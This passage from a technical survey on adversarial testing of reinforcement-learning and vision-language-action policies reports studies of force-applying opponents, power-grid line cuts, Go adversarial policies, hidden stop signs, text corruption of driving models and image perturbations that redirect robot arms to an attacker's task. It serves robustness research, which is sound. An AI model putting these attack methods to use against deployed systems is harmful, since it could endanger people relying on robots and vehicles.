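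The difficulty comes from the condition on arrivals, because the probabilities set in one town restrict those in the others. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, ruled out such connections by assuming that the adversary chooses afresh at each state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a} .$$

This property is called rectangularity, since in a rectangle each coordinate can take any value in its range whatever the other one is. The worst-case value of a fixed policy then satisfies a Bellman equation much like the one for false observations:

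$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The adversary again has its own Markov decision process, in which it chooses transition rules as its actions. Repeated substitution converges to the answer for the same reason as before. In a looser version, s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state but must choose the rules for all the actions in that state together. The best policy may then have to randomize so that the adversary cannot prepare for one particular action.

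Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only rectangular uncertainty sets allow a dynamic programming equation for every reward function. Some other sets allow one when rewards don't depend on the next state, but for each of these, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case values.

### A choice that flips

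Suppose a robot has to commit itself to one of two jobs, with a discount factor of 0.9. The risky job pays 1 per step, and after each step the robot survives to the next with probability 0.95. If it breaks, it earns nothing more. The value of this job satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times V$, so

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.855} \approx 6.90 .$$

The safe job gives a reward of 0.55 per step forever, so its discounted value is $0.55 / (1 - 0.9) = 5.5$, and the robot should take the risky one.

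Now let the adversary lower the survival probability to anything down to 0.85. The risky job is then worth only

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.765} \approx 4.26$$

in the worst case, and the safe job is the better choice. The two jobs are equally good at a survival probability of about 0.91, so an error of four percentage points in the original estimate is enough to reverse the decision.

### Why the rectangular answer is pessimistic

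Rectangularity makes no difference in this example because the adversary sets a single number, but it matters when one physical cause affects many states. Suppose the robot's path alternates between uphill and downhill steps, and its load sits either too far forward or too far back. With the load forward, the robot survives an uphill step with probability 0.95 and a downhill step with probability 0.85. With the load back, these probabilities are swapped. Either way, only half the steps are dangerous, and the risky job is worth at least 5.10.

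A rectangular set lets the adversary move the load before every step, so every step is dangerous and the value is again 4.26. If the safe job were worth 5.0, a designer using the rectangular set would choose the safe job, even though the robot would earn more from the risky job for any fixed position of the load.

The rectangular set contains all the real possibilities along with many impossible ones, so a policy that does well against it would do well in reality. But a policy that does badly may be failing only in impossible cases, such as a load that moves by itself. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that rectangular attacks tend to make the task too hard or even impossible, and that policies designed against them become too cautious. As one remedy, Zouitine and colleagues (2024) proposed limiting how fast the adversary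 may change the dynamics, so that the load could shift only gradually.

### Forces from a trained opponent

For a neural-network policy in a physics simulator, testers can't list all the states, let alone solve the equation. Instead, they choose a practical way to disturb the simulation and search for the disturbances of that kind that do the most harm.

The best-known design comes from Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act on a robot like extra forces, so they trained an opponent to apply forces to simulated robots, including Hopper, while the robot's own policy learned to withstand them. Testers can use the same design by freezing the policy and training only the opponent, as SA-RL trains an adversary to falsify observations. The budget is then a maximum force in newtons, which is easy to relate to a real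 shove. Researchers have tested legged robots this way.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues point out that an opponent that picks a new force at every step in effect creates a rectangular uncertainty set, so the same pessimism applies. The opponent can push just when the robot has one foot in the air, which a gust of wind would do only by chance. Some researchers reward the opponent partly for keeping its disturbances small. A single opponent may also learn only one way to cause a fall, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses a group of opponents instead.

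### Changes that last a whole episode

A tester can instead choose the robot's mass or the floor's friction once and hold it fixed for a whole rollout. This suits a robot that is heavier than its model or has worn feet, and it rules out the moving load. The search is also much smaller. With 20 values of mass and 20 of friction, the tester can run all 400 combinations. With more parameters there are too many combinations to run, and Schott, Gherbi and colleagues describe two alternatives. One learns which regions of the parameter space are hard for the policy. The other gives the critic the parameters as extra inputs, so that its gradient gives the direction in which to change them to lower the return. All these tests miss failures that depend on timing, such as a slip on a patch of ice exactly where a foot lands.

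A policy with memory can also learn a change that stays fixed. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary must choose which is which before the start. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at each attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9 and two steps per attempt, it earns 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers which action is rewarded earns 4.29. If the adversary could swap the actions before every attempt, memory would not help. Similarly, a robot that can work out how slippery the floor is may pass a test in which friction is fixed for each episode and fail one in which it changes at every step. Which result matters depends on how friction varies on real floors.

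### Direct shifts of the state

The third design overwrites the simulator's state. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it on a simulated four-lane highway, where the policy has to drive fast without hitting anyone. At each step, their attack slightly changed the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. It chose the change by following the critic's estimate $V(s)$ of the policy's future return downhill:

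$$s' = s - \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla V(s)}{\lVert \nabla V(s) \rVert} .$$

The attack needs the critic's weights and a simulator that lets the tester set the state, but it doesn't need a trained opponent. The new state must be valid, though the original dynamics might never lead to it.

A low $V$ is a doubtful target when only the observation is false, but it makes more sense here because the agent is actually in danger. The highway experiments support this distinction. When the attack changed the true state, following the critic did more damage than making the policy's preferred action less likely, but it did less damage when the attack changed only the observations.

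Schott, Hajri and Lamprier also compared their attack with trained opponents that disturbed the same cars. Their attack did more damage at small budgets, but the trained opponents did more at large ones. They explain that an opponent with a small budget can hardly affect the reward, so it learns little because the effect of its choices is hard to distinguish from noise. With a large budget it learns to plan ahead, but the disturbances become much less realistic. A tester who relied only on a trained opponent could therefore overestimate a policy's robustness at the small budgets that matter most in practice.

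### Opponents that cut power lines

Electricity grids suit such tests because their operators already follow the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power plant, even the one an adversary would choose. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, policies run a simulated grid by switching connections and adjusting generators, and they fail if the grid blacks out.

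*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent in one of these competitions. It could cut one line at a time, for four hours, at most once in 24 hours, and only from a list of ten lines that already went out of service for maintenance. The limits were meant to keep the problem realistic and solvable. The untrained opponent attacked at a random time and picked a line at random, favouring lines that were carrying more current than usual.

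A policy scored 0 for doing nothing and 80 for keeping the grid running to the end, with up to 20 more for saving energy. The best policy from this competition scored 71 without the opponent and 61 with it. Another from the same competition fell from 74 to 45. A strong policy from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, fell from 58 to 19. This suggests practice against the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong policy from the earlier competition to compare.

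Omnes and colleagues also checked how well each policy prepared for a line being cut, by simulating the loss of each of the ten lines at every step and looking for overloads. The policy with the highest score against the opponent, 61, was clearly the best prepared. The second-highest scorer, with 52, was hardly better prepared than a simple baseline that scored 11. They think it relied on repairing the damage afterwards. The competition score does not distinguish between preparing for a cut and recovering from one, although an operator may care about the difference.

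Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the random opponent with a trained one. This opponent could cut a line once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss blacked out the grid immediately. They tested two competition winners, KAIST and PARL, on a small 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) and on parts of a standard 118-bus grid. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). Each column is a different grid, so results can be compared only within a column.

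| Opponent | KAIST, 14-bus | KAIST, 118-bus | PARL, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Cuts a random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Cuts a random line, favouring loaded ones | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The PARL agent had won the competition in which Omnes and colleagues' opponent cut power lines at random, but it lasted only seven steps against a trained opponent. Since the opponent had to wait 50 steps between attacks, a single cut was usually enough to make PARL fail. On the larger grid, the trained opponent harmed the KAIST agent only slightly more than random cuts did, and those were already very damaging.

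Pan and colleagues' defence experiment partly shows whether any policy could have survived these attacks. After further training against the opponent, the KAIST policy lasted 333 steps under attack, compared with 46 for the original in the same experiment. Most of the early blackouts were therefore avoidable, though nobody knows how many of the later ones were.

Opponents trained against one policy also worked on others. The opponent trained against KAIST cut the survival of a third policy, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98. The opponent trained against NANYANG itself only cut it to 186, so it was not the optimal adversary for NANYANG within the same limits. Pan and colleagues conclude that the opponents learn which lines are critical, a property of the grid that hardly depends on the policy. The ranking of the policies also changed under attack. KAIST survived much longer than NANYANG without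 an opponent, but it survived only 18 steps against the opponent trained against KAIST, while NANYANG survived 98.

### Opponents limited to legal moves

In a board game, the policy's opponent is part of the environment, and the rules limit what that opponent can do. The perturbation set is all legal play, so the tester doesn't have to choose an $\epsilon$. Nobody can dismiss a failure as unrealistic, since any opponent could make the same moves, or blame it on an impossible task, since both players follow the same rules.

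*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) trained such an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo treats the ring as safe while the opponent surrounds it, and the opponent then captures it. The opponent could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits, or steps of look-ahead search, per move. A Go expert on the team learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

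KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Newly trained opponents overcame all three. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two more of the team's opponents to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained an earlier opponent further, and it won 56% of its games against the updated program at 65,536 visits per move, using the same kind of attack with a larger, oblong ring.

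The defence had some effect. The win rate was lower than Wang and colleagues had achieved against the undefended program, and Tseng and colleagues think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But changing the ring's size and shape was enough to get past the defence, which suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to tell whether a ring is safe. KataGo was superhuman throughout, so its average strength did not reveal this weakness.

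### Keeping the task possible

Without a rulebook, a tester needs another way to ensure that the task can still be done. A test by Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, shows what can go wrong. They used CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 500. They trained an adversary, which could replace any push with the worse one, to cause the largest possible loss with the fewest replacements. It averaged 7.0 replacements against a DQN policy, 7.7 against PPO and 8.7 against A2C, and they ranked A2C as the most resilient.

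The losses, however, were 488 to 491 points out of 500, so the pole fell after about 9 to 12 steps, and the adversary had chosen all but two or three of the pushes. Hardly any policy could balance a pole under those conditions, so the count mostly measures how fast a pole can fall. Behzadan and Hsu's second test, which allowed only five replacements, is more informative because the policies had a chance to recover. The DQN policy lost 462 points, PPO 268 and A2C 224.

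A fixed limit may still allow too much disturbance in one place and too little in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, a robot can recover from a strong disturbance by an adversary, but the same disturbance makes the bridge impossible to cross. If another route is nearly as good, a robust policy should take it. Otherwise, the disturbance on the bridge has to be weak enough for some policy to get across.

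Their solution, the reward-preserving attack, sets the limit by what remains achievable. An attack $\xi$ is permitted if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha \big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $Q_\xi(s,a)$ is the highest return any policy could still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$ under that attack. $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the same quantity with no attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is its value under the strongest attack in the uncertainty set. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between these two values that must remain achievable. The condition keeps the task achievable, but the policy under test may still fail completely if it responds badly.

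The risky job from earlier was worth 6.90 without an adversary and 4.26 in the worst case. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it must keep a value of at least

$$4.26 + 0.6 \times (6.90 - 4.26) \approx 5.84 .$$

The adversary may then lower the survival probability only to about 0.92 instead of 0.85. The risky job remains better than the safe one, which is worth 5.5. The choice flips only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.47. By picking $\alpha$, a tester therefore also decides how much weight to give worst-case performance relative to normal performance.

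Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested the idea on changes to the dynamics of a small grid world with a goal and several deadly squares. With a large uncertainty set, the policy from the ordinary robust calculation was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the policy reached the goal while still allowing for errors in the dynamics.

For neural networks, nobody can compute the best achievable return under every attack, so the method trains a critic to predict a reference policy's return for each size of perturbation. At every step, it considers 40 sizes and finds the largest one that the critic predicts will preserve the required share. The reference policy is a slightly older copy of the policy in training, so the limit depends on what that copy can achieve. The method therefore estimates that the task remains possible but does not guarantee it.

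They tested this version on HalfCheetah with false observations. Against a fixed policy, lowering $\alpha$ led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained policies against the attack for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained with a constant perturbation size mostly withstood only that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but in the main comparison the policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns at every size tested, and also with no perturbation. In further tests with other attacks, policies trained for one particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size than the $\alpha = 0.6$ policy.

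These results come from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues left changes to the dynamics of such robots for future work, so the evidence on dynamics still comes from the grid world.

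## What does the feedback loop do to a small error?

As an observation error goes round the loop between action and observation, its effect can shrink or grow, depending on the policy and the dynamics together.

### A loop with one number

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ that should stay at 0, such as the lean of a pole. Without control, $x$ moves 10% further from 0 at every step. The policy reads $x$ with an error $d$, at most $\epsilon$ in size, and pushes back in proportion to the reading:

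$$x' = 1.1x + u, \qquad u = -k(x + d).$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x' = (1.1 - k)\,x - kd .$$

A single error moves the state by $kd$, and each later step multiplies that displacement by $a = 1.1 - k$. The displacement shrinks toward zero if $a$ lies between −1 and 1. If $k$ is below 0.1, the policy pushes too weakly, $a$ exceeds 1, and even a tiny displacement grows.

An adversary that holds the error at its limit adds a new displacement before the old ones have gone. With $a$ between 0 and 1, they add up to

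$$k\epsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots) = \frac{k\epsilon}{1 - a} .$$

Random errors partly cancel. If each is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, its standard deviation is $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, and the state's standard deviation settles at $k(\epsilon/\sqrt{3})/\sqrt{1 - a^2}$. The table compares a firm policy with a gentle one.

| | Firm, $k = 0.6$ | Gentle, $k = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a displacement left after one step | 0.5 | 0.95 |
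| Displacement from a single error | $0.6\epsilon$ | $0.15\epsilon$ |
| Spread under random noise | $0.4\epsilon$ | $0.28\epsilon$ |
| Lasting offset under a constant error | $1.2\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ |

The gentle policy looks better in tests with a single error or random noise, but under a constant error it ends up two and a half times as far from 0 as the firm policy. A policy that tolerates noise may not tolerate a persistent, directed error, so a tester who relied on the noise test here would pick the wrong policy. A short test could also miss the problem, because the gentle policy takes 45 steps to reach 90% of its final offset, while the firm one takes four.

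The worst error sometimes changes sign from step to step. With $k = 2$, the policy overshoots at every step, so a constant error displaces the state by only about $1.05\epsilon$, but if the error changes sign at every step, the displacement grows to $20\epsilon$. An adversary has to fit its errors to the feedback loop, which is one reason to train it over whole rollouts.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the effects of random and directed errors on a small robot car. The car's policy receives its forward speed, its turning rate and a compressed version of the camera image. An attack that could change each of these numbers by up to 0.1 made the car leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. Random errors of the same maximum size caused no exits in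 five runs. The errors entered after the camera, so the experiment assumes that someone has tampered with the perception software.

Training with noise did not close the gap between random errors and directed attacks in these simulations. On a task where a car must circle without crossing a boundary, an ordinary policy broke the safety limit on 48 steps per episode under random errors, while a policy trained with noise broke it on at most 15. Under the directed attack, those figures were 97 for the ordinary policy and 72 for the noise-trained one. On a task where a drone must fly fast down a corridor, the noise-trained policy had 259 violations under attack, compared with 66 for the ordinary policy.

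### Learned policies that amplify errors

For a neural-network policy nobody can read off the factor $a$, but it is possible to measure something similar. Start two simulations from almost the same state, let the same policy control both, and see how fast they separate. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average growth rate of a very small gap. If the two simulations start a tiny distance $g_0$ apart, then for as long as the gap stays small, their distance after $t$ steps is

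$$g_t \approx g_0 \, e^{\lambda t} .$$

In the one-number example, the exponent $\lambda$ is $\ln |a|$, which is −0.69 for the firm policy and −0.05 for the gentle one. Small gaps grow exponentially when $\lambda$ is positive.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponent for policies trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks. In the three simple tasks, moving a point or balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 policies damped small changes of state, while Dreamer V3's amplified them slightly. In the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, policies from all three algorithms amplified small changes. The exponent was zero in every task when the controller did nothing, so the amplification came from the policies. In one example, changing the walker's starting torso angle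 by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps, and to different total rewards.

A policy can still perform well when small gaps grow quickly. Dreamer V3's policies for keeping the walker upright had an exponent of 0.169, so a small gap grew tenfold in about 14 steps, yet they averaged 973 points out of 1,000. The gap can't grow forever because both simulated walkers stay within the same range of postures, and they can sway out of step without either falling. The exponent shows that nobody can predict the walker's exact path from an imperfect measurement. A tester still has to measure return to find out whether an adversary can use this sensitivity to make the walker fall.

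Amplification also seems unnecessary for good performance. Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging predictions to Dreamer V3's training, which cut the exponent on the standing task to 0.065 and lowered performance by 11 points. *GIFT* (2026) fine-tunes finished policies with a similar aim and reduces the exponent by an order of magnitude while preserving task performance.

Small errors can compound in a policy that learns by copying an expert, even when the expert and the dynamics are both stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some such problems, the error of any simple, smooth imitating policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. When the actions are discrete tokens, as in a language model's tool calls, the error grows at most polynomially.

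### Hidden stop signs that cars still obey

The loop can also absorb errors that look severe when one component is tested alone. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied printed patches that stop a car's object detector from recognizing a stop sign. The driving software was a conventional pipeline, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it still ran in a closed loop.

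One study tested three published patch attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five pairings with four detectors. It filmed full-size printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. It then ran a simulated car ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, deleting detections at random at the measured rates. The patches hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, and 45% on average, but the car never ran a stop sign that it would have obeyed without the patch.

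After detection, a tracker starts following a sign once the detector has found it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames despite the SIB patch, so the tracker kept following it and the car braked.

The detector-level rates also included misses that the patch had not caused. The highest rate, 71%, was for RP2 on the detector YOLO v2, which could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands were beyond that range, and every miss in them counted as a success for the attack. Averaged in the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign was 66%. The patch made a real difference only within 10 metres, when it was nearly too late to stop even at the lowest speed.

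Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle, with two changes to how the optimizer practises on signs of different sizes:

- Earlier attacks gave every apparent size equal weight. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with size $s = Lf/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is then proportional to $1/s^2$, so small sizes should get most of the weight.
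- They restricted practice to the distances that matter, from the point where the detector can first see the sign to the point where the car can no longer stop in time.

The redesigned patches made the car run the sign in about 70% of runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the attack, detector and speed. With only one of the two changes, the car ran the sign in 20% to 28% of runs. The redesigned FTE patch hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62% of frames overall, less than the original RP2 patch's 71% on YOLO v2. The car still ran the sign in 18 of 20 runs with the FTE patch at 30 and 35 miles per hour.

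The zero for the original attacks may be too low, because the simulation deleted each detection independently. Real misses probably come in streaks, since consecutive frames look alike, and the tracker drops a sign only after a streak of misses. The result also depended on how hard the simulated car braked. When it braked more gently, and so had to start braking further away, the original FTE patch made it run the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Printed T-shirts that hide pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of runs before any redesign and in 82% afterwards.

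Production cars seem harder still to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, but worked every time in the other two. The cars commonly kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were 20 such moments and the attack succeeded independently at each with probability 0.9, it would hide the sign only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

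### Counting only the added deviation

YOLO v2 can miss a clean sign, so a test needs to subtract what happens without an adversary. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) includes this subtraction in its measure. It tests Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two vision-language-action models for driving from NVIDIA. Both are large pretrained networks that take camera images and a text instruction, write a short piece of reasoning, and output a path. The attack changed only the text, corrupting its spelling, capitalization and word order as a poor speech-to-text system might.

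Even an unperturbed simulated car drifts away from the recorded drive it should reproduce. The measure therefore subtracts that drift at each time step $t$:

$$\Delta_t = D(o'_t, o^{\text{ref}}_t) - D(o^0_t, o^{\text{ref}}_t),$$

where $D$ is a distance, $o'_t$ is the car's position with corrupted text, $o^0_t$ its position with clean text, and $o^{\text{ref}}_t$ its position in the recording. An attack succeeds if this excess averages more than 0.5 metres over at least four consecutive steps.

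In the open-loop test, the models predicted a path for each of 195 recorded scenes, and the prediction had no effect on what came next. The attacker could try up to 100 corruptions per scene and succeeded if any of them added more than 1 metre to the average error. The attack succeeded in 33.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 50 simulated scenes with one random corruption per step and no search. The attack succeeded in 72% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5.

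These pairs of figures use different thresholds, so they don't show directly how much the loop adds. With the closed-loop threshold raised to 1 metre, the success rates were 58% and 34%, still well above the open-loop rates even though the attacker no longer had 100 tries. The scenes and distance measures also differ, but the higher closed-loop rates are consistent with small deviations accumulating. The deviations also tended to persist. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues required the deviation to stay above the threshold for 11 steps instead of one, the success rate for Alpamayo 1 fell only from 76% to 68%.

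Subtracting a single unperturbed run removes the usual drift but not the random differences between runs. Two runs with clean text could also end up half a metre apart for four steps, so the 72% should be compared with how often that happens. At a threshold of 3 metres, where chance should matter less, the attack still succeeded in 32% and 20% of scenes. Few of these deviations ended in a crash. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions.

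Corruptions changed Alpamayo 1's written reasoning much more easily than its path. In the open-loop test, they altered the reasoning substantially in 84% of scenes, but changes in reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in path. As with the stop signs, success in changing an intermediate output did not reliably predict what the car would do.

### Optimizing an image over rollouts

A perturbation optimized on recorded frames changes the robot's movements, so the robot soon sees things that were never in the recording. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robot arms. The attack is meant to make the arm do the attacker's task, such as opening a drawer, while its instruction is still to push a plate.

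The standard approach records the robot doing the attacker's task, then searches for one fixed image perturbation that makes the model output the same actions on those frames. Ye and colleagues' method, TRACO, works in rounds instead:

1. Run the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and record the states it reaches.
2. At selected states, ask the same model what it would do with the attacker's instruction and a clean image. These answers become the new targets.
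3. Adjust the perturbation to bring the model's actions closer to the targets, then run the robot again.

The selection focuses on the point where the robot stops making progress, but it keeps some earlier states so that fixing a failed grasp doesn't spoil the reach before it.

In simulation tests on five models, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, perturbations optimized on recorded frames succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for TRACO. On object layouts that the optimizer had not used, the rates were 43.2% and 75.9%. Random noise within the same budget almost never redirected the robot. In one scene, three perturbations optimized on recorded frames matched the target actions on those frames more closely than TRACO's did, but all three failed when the robot ran. Ranking these attacks by their error on recorded data would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

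Tests on one of the models measured the effects of fresh targets and state selection separately. Fixed targets gave 43.6% success, fresh targets at randomly chosen states 58.4%, and fresh targets at the selected states 89.2%. In a version without the selection, mixing in states from earlier rounds lowered success from 58.4% to 36.4%, probably because the current perturbation no longer led the robot to those states. Even with the extra rollouts, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task to build the attack on this model, compared with 396 for the standard approach.

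TRACO's advantage was smaller for visible patches, where it raised the average from 46.6% to 53.5%. On one model, OFT, its visible patches did slightly worse than the standard ones. On a real arm, a printed TRACO patch redirected the robot in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a standard patch. Two equally good patches would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for an advantage comes mainly from simulation.

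### Two ways to misread the results

Closed-loop tests have measurement problems that single-frame tests don't, and these problems are easy to see in policies trained to respect safety limits. Such a policy collects reward but must also keep its total cost below a limit. In the tasks here, the cost is the number of steps on which the policy breaks a rule, such as by speeding or leaving a permitted area.

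Fan and colleagues attacked policies of this kind without access to their weights. They used 20 recordings of safe behaviour per policy, and practice in the same simulated task, to train a stand-in policy, a model of the dynamics and a score for how unlike safe behaviour a state looks. They then computed the perturbation by following the gradient through all three. It caused more violations than random errors did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget.

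On a task where a drone flies in a circle, total cost stopped being a reliable measure of the attack's strength. The average rose from 27.2 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 to 54.8 at 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at 0.10. Total cost is the rate of violations multiplied by the number of steps, and the stronger attacks ended episodes early, which left fewer steps in which violations could occur. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, while the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. For the robot car on the indoor track, Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every step remaining after an exit as a violation.

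Reward can also be misleading. On the drone's corridor task, the average return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, while violations rose from 9 to 256 out of a possible 300. Both returns were below the 1,137 that the policy earned without an attack, so a comparison with clean performance would at least have raised suspicion. On a simulated driving task, even that comparison would have failed to reveal the problem. The return stayed between 247 and 256, against 256.5 without an attack, while the average number of speeding violations rose from 0.01 to 11.9.

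Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had explained why this happens in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. A safety limit matters only if breaking it can increase the reward, as speeding does when the reward is for speed. Any policy that gets more reward than the best safe policy must be unsafe, since otherwise it would be the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues call such policies tempting. They built an attack that picks the false observation leading to the highest reward. On a task where a car is rewarded for running fast, the attack raised the return from 561 to 625 and the safety cost from 0.16 to 184. On two of their three circling tasks, the same attack lowered the reward substantially but still increased violations.

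An adversary trained to minimise the policy's reward may miss the perturbations that cause safety violations. Liu and colleagues tested the maximal action difference attack, which changes the policy's behaviour as much as the budget allows. It reduced reward well, but on the car's circling task it caused fewer violations than random noise did. They suggest that a car earning less reward may also stay further from the boundary.

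## What makes a perturbation realistic?

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of an observation error, which is a poor guide to whether the error could ever occur.

### What a norm limit allows and excludes

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3 degrees on the walking robot's tilt reading, the adversary can shift the reading 3 degrees to the left at one step and 3 degrees to the right at the next, a fiftieth of a second later. A body that really moved like that would be rotating at 300 degrees per second, and the robot's other readings would look quite different. In images, the same freedom produces visual noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. With a budget of 15/255 per pixel, projected gradient descent covers the scene in visible noise that looks nothing like a normal camera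 image, but it does not change where the pedestrians appear.

The same 15/255 budget excludes common errors. If a camera mount slips and the picture shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white line on dark asphalt may change by half the brightness range, more than eight times the budget. Glare that hides a pedestrian can change the picture even more. Tests with norm limits therefore leave out many errors that change the meaning of a scene.

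A norm limit is still useful because it can keep a perturbation too small to change the right action. If the policy then chooses a much worse action, it has made a mistake. A larger perturbation may hide information the policy needs. For example, a driver who cannot see a pedestrian has no reason to brake. Testers who drop the norm limit, or who alter the text of a task, need another way to know that the task is still solvable.

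### Rotated, shifted and blurred images

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari policies with image changes that a badly mounted or adjusted camera might cause: altered brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, sideways shifts, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. Each test applied one fixed change to every frame, so it didn't require access to the policy's weights or computing a new perturbation at each step.

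In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary DQN-type policy's score by more than 99%. In JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel reduced the score by 87%, while a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest action-changing perturbation reduced it by 45%. Korkmaz also measured how different the altered frames looked from the originals using LPIPS, which compares two images by the internal activations of a neural network and roughly matches human judgement. By this measure, the simple changes stayed closer to the original than the gradient-based attack did in 27 of 30 comparisons.

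Training against norm-bounded perturbations did not help much. Korkmaz tested two policies trained this way, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, on BankHeist and Pong. Rotation, shifting and the change of perspective each reduced both policies' scores by at least 99% in both games. The perturbed games were probably still playable, since a person could easily play Pong on a screen tilted by 3 degrees.

Korkmaz goes further and argues that ordinarily trained policies are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The comparison above can't show this because almost every policy collapsed, but there is evidence from milder changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. The proposed explanation is that gradient-based perturbations mostly add fine detail, so training against them leaves a policy vulnerable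 to other kinds of change. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost only 0.3% of its score under blur, which fits this explanation because blur removes fine detail. But RADIAL lost 98% under the same blur, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

### Limits on the change between steps

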